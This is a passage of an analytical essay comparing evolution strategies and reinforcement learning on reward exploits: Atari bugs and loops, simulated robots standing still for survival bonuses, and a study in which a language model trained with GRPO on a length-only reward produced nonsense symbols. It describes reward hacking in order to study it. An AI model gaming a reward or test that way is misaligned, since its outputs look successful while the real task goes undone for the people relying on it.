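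The other exploit used a bug. After finishing the first round, the player hopped from cube to cube in no obvious order. The game did not move on to the second round, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, did not know this version's code but said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". According to Kotaku, human players have reproduced the bug in tool-assisted runs by stepping on certain cubes before the level changes.

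The bug accounts for almost all of the 263,242 points. In 22 of the 30 test episodes, the same network started from slightly different conditions and got a low score. If each of those episodes scored 6,000 and each of the other eight scored 970,000, the mean would be about 263,000 and the standard deviation about 434,000, close to the reported 263,242 and 433,050. On these assumptions, a typical episode of the record-setting policy scored about half the 12,775 points that the best OpenAI ES policy got in each of its 30 episodes.

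Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* quotes the researchers on how training may have found the bug. ES first had to learn to nearly complete the first round, which took many small improvements. The researchers suspect that one noisy copy of the network then hit the bug, received the largest weight in the average, and moved the network towards a region where more copies did the same.

Canonical ES may have been the only method to find the bug because of how it weights the copies. It averages the 50 best, and the copy in place $i$ gets a weight proportional to $\ln 50.5 - \ln i$. The best copy therefore gets about 8% of the total weight, however far it leads. If ten of the 798 copies hit the bug and take the top ten places, they account for about half of the update. OpenAI ES spreads its weight over the ranks of all the copies, so the top copy gets only about 0.25%. But with three runs per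 method, luck is an equally good explanation for the result.

Other forms of ES have not come close to that score. In *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* (2024), Wong, de Nobel and colleagues trained three of them on Q\*bert, with five runs each. Their policies were much simpler, with no hidden layers, and read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The best one scored 14,700. ES got stuck in a poor strategy more often than it found a very high-scoring one. In most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Seaquest runs, the submarine dived to the sea floor, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen.

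Salimans and colleagues list average Q\*bert scores of 13,752 for A3C and 15,759 for A2C, both policy-gradient methods. Agents with such scores had probably finished the first round many times, so they had chances to trigger the bug, but they clearly did not learn to exploit it. Some later reinforcement learning agents have scored far higher. To tell whether they used the bug, someone would have to watch the episodes for the blinking platforms, because a skilled player could also earn a high score by completing round after round.

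### How the settings change the exploits

The baiting trick works only because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue after the player loses a life. If the episode ended at the first death, the agent would earn nothing more after jumping off the pyramid.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that many reinforcement learning agents have trained under the other rule, which ends each episode at the first lost life. Two examples are the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. Their developers trained them under this rule but tested them on complete games. These agents could not have learned to trade lives for points in Q\*bert, however well they searched.

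Reinforcement learning does find tricks of this kind when the settings allow them. In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player through a series of levels. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that deep reinforcement learning agents learned to die at a precise moment, which made them repeat part of the first level. They scored more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

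*First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising places and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a temple, one version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. A bug in the emulator's version of the game stops a player on its last life from reaching the next level, so the researchers ended episodes at the first death. This also removed the reason to sacrifice lives.

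These agents played different games from ES, so they did not find the same exploit. But they exploited the same kind of gap in the scoring, which awards points and deducts none for a lost life.

The second setting is *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Researchers often use it in reinforcement learning so that one method can handle games with very different scoring scales. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this drew their agents towards large prizes. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to kill enemies at the place where they appear, but it could not tell when the invincibility was about to run out.

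With reward clipping, killing the enemy in Q\*bert would give no more reward than changing the colour of one cube, so baiting it would be much less attractive. The blinking-platform bug would probably still be worth exploiting if the game awards its points in many separate increments.

Reward clipping can also create an exploit. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to maximize the clipped reward by avoiding strikes and spares and knocking the pins down one at a time, which made it worse at the game.

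| Change to the environment | Baiting the enemy in Q\*bert | The blinking-platform bug | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at the first death | Stops working | Should still work, since it needs no deaths | Stops the tricks in Road Runner and Montezuma's Revenge |
| Clip rewards | Pays much less | Probably still pays | Creates the Bowling exploit |
| Shorten the time limit | Allows fewer cycles | Earns fewer points | Limits every endless loop |
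| Repair the game's code | Still works | Stops working | Depends on the bug |

By the repair test, Q\*bert has two separate flaws, and a reinforcement learning agent with the usual settings could have reached only one of them. The lack of a matching exploit is therefore hard to interpret.

Toromanoff and colleagues also measured how much such settings affect ordinary performance. They retrained Rainbow without ending episodes at the first death, let it use all 18 joystick actions, and made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

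### A tunnel and some endless loops

Evolution and reinforcement learning have found the same strategy in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The best canonical ES policy opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, so it could destroy many bricks in a short time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say this looks similar to the best strategies from reinforcement learning. But the ES policy was unreliable. Its run averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starting positions it quickly lost the game.

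Evolution and reinforcement learning both find the tunnel strategy in Breakout, but it's hard to call it an exploit, because the player's goal is to destroy bricks and the tunnel destroys them faster. It shows that the two kinds of method can find the same unusual behaviour, but not that they fail at the task in the same way.

Endless scoring loops are better candidates. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, applied four evolutionary algorithms to 61 games, with 15,000 episodes of training for each game. The algorithms included conventional neuroevolution (CNE), which evolves the weights of a fixed network, and HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. They found loops in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull that could have gone on scoring forever if play had not been limited to 50,000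 frames, or about 13 minutes.

The University of Texas at Austin's project page, *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, explains how the loops work. In Krull, the player earns an extra life by surviving the Widow of the Web scene, loses it while crossing a desert, and returns to the web to earn another. The researchers suspect a design flaw, since most Atari games award extra lives at rising score thresholds. In Elevator Action, the player keeps jumping and ducking while defeating enemies. Bullets sometimes touch it and trigger its death animation, but it doesn't die, which may be a bug. In Gopher, the player defends its last carrot with very fast reactions, so that loop looks more like skilled play.

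Deep reinforcement learning has found loops in two of the same games. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with a newer method, on 61 games. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, and the agent collected it over and over until time ran out. The researchers report very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Krull, Kangaroo and Tutankham.

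The overlap in Krull and Elevator Action is the best evidence on Atari that evolution and reinforcement learning share exploits. Both studies let episodes run until the game was over, so both kinds of agent could have used a loop that loses a life on every lap. But Toromanoff and colleagues don't describe what the agent did on each lap in those two games, so we can't tell whether the agents used the same flaw or just looped in the same game. The loops in the evolutionary study could raise the score without limit, while Toromanoff and colleagues describe theirs as traps that gave small rewards and kept the agent from a better strategy.

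The two methods may also have searched in similar ways. One of Rainbow's six improvements, noisy networks, explores by adding noise to the network's weights. The loop that both HyperNEAT and a descendant of Rainbow found is therefore weak evidence about whether parameter noise and action noise lead to the same exploits.

### Staying in one place

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, compared the two methods more directly. They trained agents with OpenAI ES and with PPO on Breakout and Centipede, a game in which the player moves around the bottom of the screen and shoots at a descending insect. They ran each experiment five times and recorded where the player spent its time. In both games, the ES agents moved to one position and stayed there for most of the game. The PPO agents kept moving, and in Breakout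 they learned to intercept the ball from different positions.

Staying still worked better than PPO's approach in Centipede and worse in Breakout. Milano and Nolfi give no scores for these games, but results from other studies show the same pattern. The first five columns below come from Salimans and colleagues, and the last comes from *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018). The studies used different settings, so only large gaps between scores are informative.

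| Game | OpenAI ES | HyperNEAT | DQN | A3C | A2C | Evolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 7,784 | 25,275 | 3,773 | 3,306 | 2,773 | 24,708 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 2.8 | 304 | 552 | 369 | 13.2 |

Wilson and colleagues evolved small programs instead of neural networks. Each program had up to 40 operations, such as averaging the pixels of an image or comparing two numbers. At each step, the algorithm made nine mutated versions of the current best program and kept any that did at least as well. An early Centipede program just held the joystick down and to the left while firing, without using any information from the screen. This moved the player to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and kept it there. Later programs dodged some enemies, but most of these programs then returned to the corner.

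Whether hiding in the corner is an exploit depends on the purpose of the task. It is good play if the purpose is a high Centipede score. But researchers use Atari games to test whether a program can learn to act on what is on the screen, and a program that doesn't use the screen input fails that test however high it scores. Wilson and colleagues call the simplicity of such programs "disconcerting" because they do not seem to have learned about the game.

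The same question arises in Kung-Fu Master, where we can also compare two representations, a neural network and a program. Hausknecht and colleagues used CNE to evolve a network that scored 99,800, against a human record of 65,130. Its player sat still and attacked whoever came near instead of exploring the map. Wilson and colleagues evolved a program that scored about 57,800 by alternating a crouching punch with small sideways steps. The five deep reinforcement learning methods in their comparison scored between 24,288 and 40,835.

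Evolution therefore produced a similar minimal strategy both as network weights and as program text, although the two players did not behave identically. The paper reports that its author tried the crouching punch by hand, scored better than with normal play, and now uses no other attack in that game. What looks like cheating by a program may therefore be a strategy that human players had overlooked.

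Milano and Nolfi attribute the difference between ES and PPO to the noise each method uses. Their ES policies acted almost deterministically, so they could hold a precise position. PPO adds strong random variation to its actions, especially early in training, which Milano and Nolfi argue prevents it from learning such a strategy.

The explanation works better for holding a precise position in the middle of the screen than for holding a corner. If the player slips out of a corner, the next push brings it back, so the strategy tolerates slips, much as the cart's rocking in the doorway does. PPO's noise also usually falls during training, so the strategy should become easier to hold later.

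Wilson and colleagues suggest a different cause. Evolution selects programs by their total score for an episode, so a single action that works well on average can beat a more complicated policy before that policy has had time to improve. Deep reinforcement learning trains on individual frames and can improve its responses to particular situations. The same evolutionary algorithm did find a more complicated policy in Boxing, where its program follows the opponent, jabs, and pins it against the ropes.

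Training ES on Centipede with as much action noise as PPO could separate the two explanations. If ES still stayed in one place, the way it scores whole episodes would be the more likely cause. If it began to move around, that would support Milano and Nolfi's explanation. They added action noise to ES on simulated robots, but not on these games.

Wilson and colleagues also noticed that agents trained by the same kind of method, whether evolution or deep reinforcement learning, tend to do well on the same games. Kangaroo is an exception, where OpenAI ES averaged 11,200 and an improved version of DQN averaged 11,204, while HyperNEAT scored 800 and A3C scored 106. It is also one of the games in which Rainbow-IQN got stuck in a loop, collecting easy rewards on the first level without trying to reach the next. The nearly equal scores could mean that ES and the improved DQN found the same loop,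 but neither study describes how its agent played.

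## Simulated walking robots: one reward flaw, different outcomes

Experiments on simulated walking robots come closer than the Atari comparisons to showing how evolution and reinforcement learning respond to the same known flaw under the same settings. Many of these tasks give the robot points just for not falling over. Adding or removing those points changes which optimizers produce a robot that walks and which produce one that stands still.

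### The bonus for staying upright

The walking tasks in PyBullet, a free physics simulator, include Hopper, a single leg with three motorized joints, and Walker2D, a pair of legs with six joints in total. Neither robot can tip over sideways. Each is supposed to travel towards a distant target as fast as it can. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps but ends early if the robot's torso drops too low.

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, list the terms of the reward. For Hopper and Walker2D, each step earns

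$$r_t = v_t + 1 - 2.0\,e_t - 0.1\,q_t - 0.1\,k_t,$$

and a fall costs one point. Here $v_t$ is the speed towards the target, and the constant 1 is the bonus for staying upright. The electricity cost $e_t$ depends on how hard the motors drive moving joints. The stall cost $q_t$ is the average squared motor command, so it applies even when a joint doesn't move. The last term, $k_t$, counts the joints that have reached their limits. The bonus is meant to help, since a robot that keeps falling over has little chance to learn to walk.

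Suppose one robot finds a stable posture that needs almost no motor force and holds it for the whole episode. With the bonus of one point per step, it earns about 1,000 points. A second robot walks, gaining 1.5 points per step for speed and losing 0.5 to penalties, but it trips at step 300. With the bonus, it earns 2 points per step and loses one for the fall, for a total of 599, so standing still scores higher than walking clumsily. Without the bonus, the standing robot earns nothing and the walker earns 299.

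A robot that walked equally fast without falling would earn 2,000 points with the bonus, so standing still is only a local optimum. It scores higher than the clumsy walking that an optimizer would usually have to pass through before learning to walk well. Consistent with this, the robots trained in *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) averaged about 2,300 points on Hopper and 2,460 on Walker2D. The reward is still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, even though the highest-scoring robot walks.

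### Four optimizers, with and without the bonus

Milano and Nolfi trained robots on both tasks with OpenAI ES, PPO and two other gradient-based methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). TD3 learns a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and adds noise to the actions only while collecting experience. SAC learns a policy that chooses actions partly at random, and rewards that randomness to keep the policy exploring.

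They ran each method ten times with the bonus and ten times without it, then tested the best agent from each run for five episodes. They measured the distance travelled, which the bonus cannot inflate.

| Method | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ES | Stands still | Walks |
| PPO | Walks | Falls after a few steps |
| TD3 | Does better than without it | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs |
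| SAC | Similar average distance, with less variation between runs | Walks in most runs |

The ES robots avoided falling by staying still, which earned them only the bonus. This is a clear exploit, and removing one term from the reward stopped it. Milano and Nolfi publish the distances only as box plots, so their results show more reliably which methods produced walking than how far the robots walked.

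The third task was Bipedal Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain with obstacles. Without the bonus, all four methods learned to walk, and adding it reduced the distance each one covered, as the environment view would predict. But some of the robots could have walked cautiously instead of standing still, so this is weaker evidence of a shared exploit than if all four had stood still.

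Milano and Nolfi infer that the bonus helps methods that can't learn to walk without it and harms those that can. With SAC, the bonus probably helped the runs that would otherwise have failed and held back some of the others, so the average stayed about the same.

ES and PPO differed in network size as well as update rule. On Hopper and Walker2D, ES trained a network with 64 internal neurons, while PPO trained one with two layers of 256. Their results differ so starkly that network size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

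### Random actions, exploration and discounting

Milano and Nolfi think the main cause is how randomly each policy acts, as with Centipede and Breakout. PPO's random movements would knock over a robot that was trying to stand still, so the robot has to learn to balance before it can walk. The bonus reinforces balancing during that first stage.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it fits ES and PPO, the two methods that inspired it, but not TD3 or SAC. TD3 has a deterministic policy, as ES does, but it needed the bonus on Walker2D and did not get stuck standing still. SAC usually learned to walk without the bonus, even though its policy is random like PPO's.

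To account for this, Milano and Nolfi add that the methods differ in their ability to explore, and that SAC explores better because it is rewarded for randomness. That may be true, but exploration ability is hard to measure separately from success at the task, so it is easy to use as an explanation after the fact. TD3 is also an imperfect counterexample, since its training experience includes some action noise.

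A more direct test is to add action noise to ES, which Milano and Nolfi did on Hopper, Walker2D and a simulated humanoid. Very small noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, improved performance on Hopper and the humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. Noise like that PPO learns with, which starts with a standard deviation near 1, made performance worse on all three. But they do not report whether strong noise stopped ES robots from standing still for the bonus, as their explanation predicts it would.

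The size of the bonus also affects the outcome. Reda and colleagues trained TD3 on Walker2D with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per timestep, ten times each. With no bonus the robot fell forwards, and with a bonus of 1 it learned to walk. With a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step. A gradient-based method can therefore exploit the same flaw as ES, with much the same behaviour, if the bonus is larger. Nobody in these studies ran ES with a bonus of 5, but it would very probably stand still, as it did with a bonus of 1.

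TD3 could also get stuck at the ordinary bonus when Reda and colleagues changed what the policy controls. Normally the policy sets the force at each joint. In the changed version, it chose a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller supplied the force. This made the exploit easier to express with the same optimizer and bonus, because a policy could keep the robot standing by outputting the same angles at every step. The problem was worst in Walker2D, and the researchers got around it by first training the robot from more varied starting poses.

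Discounting is another possible reason why ES learns to stand still at a smaller bonus than TD3 does. ES compares total scores for whole episodes, while Reda and colleagues' version of TD3 uses a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each future step count 1% less than the one before it. With this discounting and a bonus of 1, standing still forever is worth 100 points, while the clumsy walker that falls at step 300 is worth about 190. Discounting reverses the ranking because most of the standing robot's advantage comes late in the episode.

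Let $b$ be the bonus and $g$ the points per step that a walker earns from moving, after costs. Ignoring the small penalty for a fall, the walker beats a standing robot on total score if it lasts more than $1000\,b/(b+g)$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it only needs to last more than $\ln(1+b/g)/0.01005$ steps. The table uses $g=1$.

| Bonus per step | Steps needed on total score | Steps needed with discounting |
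|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any progress is enough | Any progress is enough |
| 1 | 500 | 69 |
| 5 | 833 | 178 |

This explanation fits TD3 better than the one based on random actions, because it predicts that robots trained with TD3 are less likely than those trained with ES to stop walking for a bonus of 1, but more likely to stop when the bonus is 5. It doesn't explain why robots trained with PPO fall over without the bonus, and Milano and Nolfi's account of that is more convincing. It is also only a conjecture, because none of these experiments tested whether changing the discount factor makes the robots stop walking.

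The constant bonus can also cause SAC to fail if the rule for ending episodes changes. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trained SAC on another version of Hopper without resetting the robot on a timer. In most runs it achieved a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but it earned less than 1,000 points per episode. Removing the constant bonus and adding a penalty for falls made it perform as well as ordinary SAC. This suggests that falls had reduced the reward too little, so the robot's behaviour was probably different from standing still.

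### Reward functions fitted to one optimizer

The earlier study by Pagliuca and colleagues shows that reward can be a misleading measure of success. They trained robots with OpenAI ES and PPO on five PyBullet tasks, ten times each, using the standard rewards. ES earned more reward than PPO on Hopper, Walker2D, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. PPO earned more only on the humanoid. But the PPO robots walked much further towards the target. In most ES runs on the first four tasks, the robot settled into a motionless posture, and on the humanoid it moved about on the spot to delay its fall.

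Pagliuca and colleagues then designed rewards for ES. On Hopper and Walker2D, rewarding speed alone was enough. HalfCheetah also needed a penalty for joints at their limits. Ant needed that penalty plus a small stall penalty and an upright bonus of 0.01, a hundredth of the original. The humanoid needed six terms, including a bonus of 0.75. With these rewards, ES produced good walking in most or all runs.

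PPO did badly with the new rewards on every task except the humanoid. On Hopper and Walker2D it never started to improve. On HalfCheetah and Ant it improved at first and then got worse. One optimizer can therefore need a bonus that traps another, and the designers of the standard rewards had reinforcement learning in mind. Reward functions written by a language model may likewise be suited to PPO if it is the only method used to test them.

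Pagliuca and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison should give each kind of optimizer its own reward. Separate rewards make sense for comparing performance, but they make shared exploits harder to study because the optimizers no longer face the same environment. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) follows this reasoning. It uses a reward designed for ES and omits a comparison with PPO, which would have needed a separate reward.

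Other researchers have removed the bonus only for methods that search over parameters. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested augmented random search, a method closely related to ES, on MuJoCo tasks. The method adds noise to the weights of a linear policy, which has no hidden layers. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. The MuJoCo humanoid gets 5 points for every step it stays up, so it can earn almost 5,000 points without going anywhere. Mania and colleagues therefore rejected the lower thresholds other researchers had used for success, such as 2,500, and required 6,000. Lehman and colleagues used the same score to pick humanoid policies for their robustness experiment.

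Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training but restored it to evaluate the finished policies. The best humanoid policies trained this way averaged more than 11,500 points, far more than a robot could earn by standing still. This is strong evidence that the search gets stuck on standing still even though other behaviour earns more under the full reward.

Wong and colleagues found the same difference with three other forms of ES. On MuJoCo tasks, their ES robots stayed upright without moving forwards, while the gradient-based methods did not get stuck. They too removed the bonus only for ES. This solved their practical problem, but it also means that the final scores alone don't reveal the exploit.

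ES does not always learn to stand still. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran OpenAI ES on the MuJoCo versions of Hopper and Walker2D, with a bonus of 1 point per step for staying upright. The best robots averaged 3,284 points on Hopper and 5,087 on Walker2D, while standing still could have earned only about 1,000. They used the same small network size and the same number of training steps as on PyBullet, where most of their ES robots stood still.

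The balance between the bonus and the other reward terms may explain the difference. If the MuJoCo robots stayed up for the whole episode, they earned about 2.3 and 4.1 points per step from moving, compared with about 1.3 and 1.5 for Reda and colleagues' robots on PyBullet. When moving earns more, a clumsy walker outscores a standing robot sooner. But this can't be the full explanation, because Wong and colleagues' ES did get stuck on MuJoCo. The form of the policy may also matter, since Wong and colleagues trained linear policies, whereas Pagliuca and colleagues used a hidden layer.

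Results for one version of Hopper may not carry over to another. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested SAC on the versions in two software libraries, Gym and DeepMind Control. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind Control version. Gym ends episodes early, but this did not explain the difference.

More recent work often uses Brax, a newer simulator that still has the flaw. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) describes Brax tasks for evolutionary algorithms that include a survival reward of 1 point per step. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) compares ES with PPO on Brax's Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compares PPO with NEAT, which evolves a network's structure along with its weights, on a HalfCheetah that must cross obstacles. PPO did well on medium-height obstacles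 but failed dramatically on high ones, where NEAT's performance fell less sharply. These comparisons measure how well each method learns the task. Nobody seems to have repeated Milano and Nolfi's test in Brax by training each optimizer with and without the survival reward.

### Which gaits count as exploits

Standing still for the bonus and the humanoid's movement on the spot are both exploits, because they earn a high reward without making progress. Falling forwards without the bonus was a different kind of failure for the PPO and TD3 robots that did it, because their scores stayed low. They may have earned a little for the lunge, but the episode then ended. But falling was an exploit for Karl Sims's tall creatures, because it earned them high scores.

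Unusual ways of walking are harder to classify. Salimans and colleagues found that ES sometimes taught the MuJoCo humanoid to walk sideways or backwards. They never saw these gaits with TRPO, which they took as a sign that ES explores differently. Mania and colleagues trained the humanoid with random search from 100 random seeds and found robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in the runs that learned more slowly.

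This is some evidence that noise in the parameters leads to a wider range of gaits, but Salimans and colleagues do not say how many runs of each method they inspected. Mania and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers saw several humanoid gaits when using a distributed version of PPO. Methods that search over parameters are therefore not the only ones that produce varied gaits.

Walking backwards would be an exploit if the designer wanted a humanlike gait and forgot to reward it, but not if the purpose is to reach the target quickly, since the robot does reach it. A designer could discourage walking backwards with a term like the one in Pagliuca and colleagues' humanoid reward for ES, which deducts 0.1 points for every radian by which the robot faces away from the target. A robot walking backwards would lose about 0.3 points per step.

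An earlier version of the reward led to a much clearer exploit in the same humanoid. Robots trained with ES pushed their joints past their limits for several steps, and the simulator applied an opposing force. The robots then reversed their motors so that both forces acted in the same direction, which launched them towards the target in physically unrealistic jumps before they fell. Pagliuca and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. They tried PPO only on the fixed reward, so we don't know whether it would have found the exploit too.

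## Training language models: do evolution strategies exploit rewards less than reinforcement learning?

On the walking robots, ES was the method that got stuck on a flawed reward. With language models, the reported result is the opposite. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers and found that GRPO sometimes exploited the reward while ES did not. In the latest version of their paper, they conclude that ES is "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking than gradient-based methods. This general claim about optimizers rests mainly on one experiment with one reward.

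### A reward that measures only length

The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. Each question had a reference answer, which was the shortest correct one. If $y$ is the model's response and $s$ is the reference answer, the reward was

$$R = -\,|\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)|,$$

with lengths in characters. Nothing in the reward checked whether the response was correct. One of the questions was "Name one primary color", with the reference answer "Red". Some possible responses would earn the following rewards.

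| Response | Correct? | Characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| #%# | No | 3 | 0 |
| Cat | No | 3 | 0 |
| Blue | Yes | 4 | −1 |
| Red is a primary color. | Yes | 23 | −20 |

Zero is the highest possible reward, so three random symbols do as well as the reference answer and better than "Blue".

Training used only two questions, with the answers "8" and "No", and testing used eight others. Qiu and colleagues report rewards on a scale where 1 means a reply is exactly the right length and 0 means it is 2,000 characters off. A model that replied to all eight test questions with the same two symbols, or with "No", would miss the right length by about one character on average and score 0.9994.

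This exploit scores no higher than the best honest behaviour, unlike in the cart example, where rocking in the doorway far outscores honest delivery. A model that gives the shortest correct answer always gets the length exactly right, which a model with one stock reply cannot do. An optimizer can therefore gain a lot of reward by abandoning long correct answers, but gains nothing by choosing nonsense over short correct ones.

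### What the two methods learned

Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO with eleven KL penalty strengths, from 0 to 1, and ES with three noise sizes and no KL penalty. They trained the model four times per setting, for 1,000 iterations each time. Both methods used 30 responses to each question per iteration. The table gives the settings they report in detail, all of which had a mean test reward above 0.85.

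| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, noise 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
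| ES, noise 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

ES reached rewards similar to GRPO's while changing the model's output less. Its results also varied much less between runs, and it needed no penalty to keep the model from producing nonsense.

However, the averages exclude every model that hacked the reward. The first two rows therefore cover only the GRPO runs that didn't hack it, and the table doesn't include their number. The excluded models may well have scored higher, since consistent nonsense of about the right length would earn more than 0.99. Qiu and colleagues stress that ES avoided hacking while earning a reward comparable to that of GRPO without a penalty, but that GRPO average comes only from runs that also avoided hacking.

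ES was also well short of the maximum reward, though its mean rewards look closer. A mean of 0.889 means that responses missed the target length by 222 characters on average, and 0.919 means they missed it by 162. Most responses could have been a short paragraph, or most could have been a single word while a few ran on for pages. Either way, further training might have changed ES's behaviour.

The number of runs is also small. ES produced no nonsense in twelve runs, four at each of three noise sizes. If ES hacked this reward in one run out of five on average, twelve clean runs in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. GRPO was clean in 36 runs across nine penalty strengths of 0.0167 or higher.

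### From the first version of the paper to the latest

The conciseness experiment has the same design in the first version of the paper, from September 2025, and the February 2026 version, but the later version makes broader claims. It adds that ES is inherently less susceptible to reward hacking, and infers that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original model. As support, it cites the conciseness experiment and the work of Lehman and colleagues, who measured how well policies withstand noise in their parameters and did not count exploits. Qiu and colleagues still list a lower tendency to reward hacking among the advantages of ES on their poster for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

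The newer version does improve another comparison, on the arithmetic game Countdown, by adding a second implementation of GRPO. The smallest model solved at most 0.5% of the test problems when trained with the original implementation, but 13.0% with the new one, close to the 14.4% it solved with ES. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* also compared ES with GRPO from the same software library, but got a different ranking. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the two papers report similar scores for ES, 16.8% and 15.2%, but very different scores for GRPO, 14.9% and 37.6%.

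For accuracy, how researchers set up GRPO mattered more than whether they used GRPO or ES. The same could be true of reward hacking, but nobody has repeated the conciseness experiment with a different GRPO setup.

### Random tokens as an explanation

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that GRPO draws each token at random, which gives it many chances to sample a single token that hacks the reward. If every iteration uses both training questions, a GRPO run samples 60,000 responses, and a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about six times. Each appearance could have a large effect. If one response in a group has the right length and the other 29 are each 100 characters too long, the first has an advantage of about +5.4 and the others have about −0.19 each.

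But "8" would earn the same advantage as "#", and a model that has just read "3 + 5 =" is far more likely to sample "8". Random tokens therefore explain how GRPO could sample nonsense, but not why it would converge to it.

Perhaps the updates that teach the model to stop early are large enough to damage its choice of words. This would fit further runs in which Qiu and colleagues varied GRPO's learning rate and found that both the reward and the KL divergence rose with it. The best rewards, above 0.85, came from the highest learning rate with a penalty of 0 or 0.01, and these are the settings in which nonsense appeared. GRPO may have produced nonsense because these settings led to the largest updates, rather than because it samples tokens at random.

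This would also explain how a small penalty could help. Once all 30 responses in a group have the right length, all their advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty still changes the model, pulling it back towards words the original model would have used. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective corrects a model that has started writing nonsense of the right length.

The methods also differ in how they choose tokens, which makes the result harder to interpret. During training, each noisy copy in ES always picked its most probable token (greedy decoding). The ES runs may therefore have stayed clean more because of greedy decoding than because of how ES updates the weights. Training ES with randomly sampled tokens would separate the two effects. If nonsense then appeared, the explanation based on random tokens would be right, but the protection would come from greedy decoding, and other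 optimizers could get it too.

The researchers evaluated the finished models by sampling 20 responses to each test question, so greedy decoding probably didn't hide nonsense that the models would otherwise have produced.

### The neighbourhood explanation

Qiu and colleagues' other explanation is that ES needs a neighbourhood of good solutions, which a hacked solution usually lacks. As the smoothing calculation showed, this protects ES here only if the reward peak for nonsense is narrow.

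That is hard to believe for this reward. Missing the right length by ten characters lowers the reward by only 0.005 on the reported scale. If noise changed a copy's output from "##" to "%", "#%#%" or any other short string, the copy would keep almost all of its reward. Noise might easily disrupt the tendency to stop early, but short correct answers depend on that tendency too.

Readers of the paper raised a similar objection on the forum LessWrong, under a post called *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*. One commenter doubted that hacks are more brittle than other solutions in general, because neither the model nor the reward function treats them as a separate category. (The post itself says ES hacked the conciseness reward in a couple of cases, but the paper reports none.)

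The discussion also raised the point that a single copy that finds a hack would pull the whole model towards it. The size of this pull follows from the update rule. ES rescales its scores just as GRPO does, so if one of 30 copies succeeds and the rest score equally poorly, the successful copy gets a weight of about 5.4. With the learning rate used here, which is half the noise size, that moves the model about 9% of the way towards that copy. Whether any of the next 30 copies also hack the reward depends on how wide the hack is, which nobody has measured.

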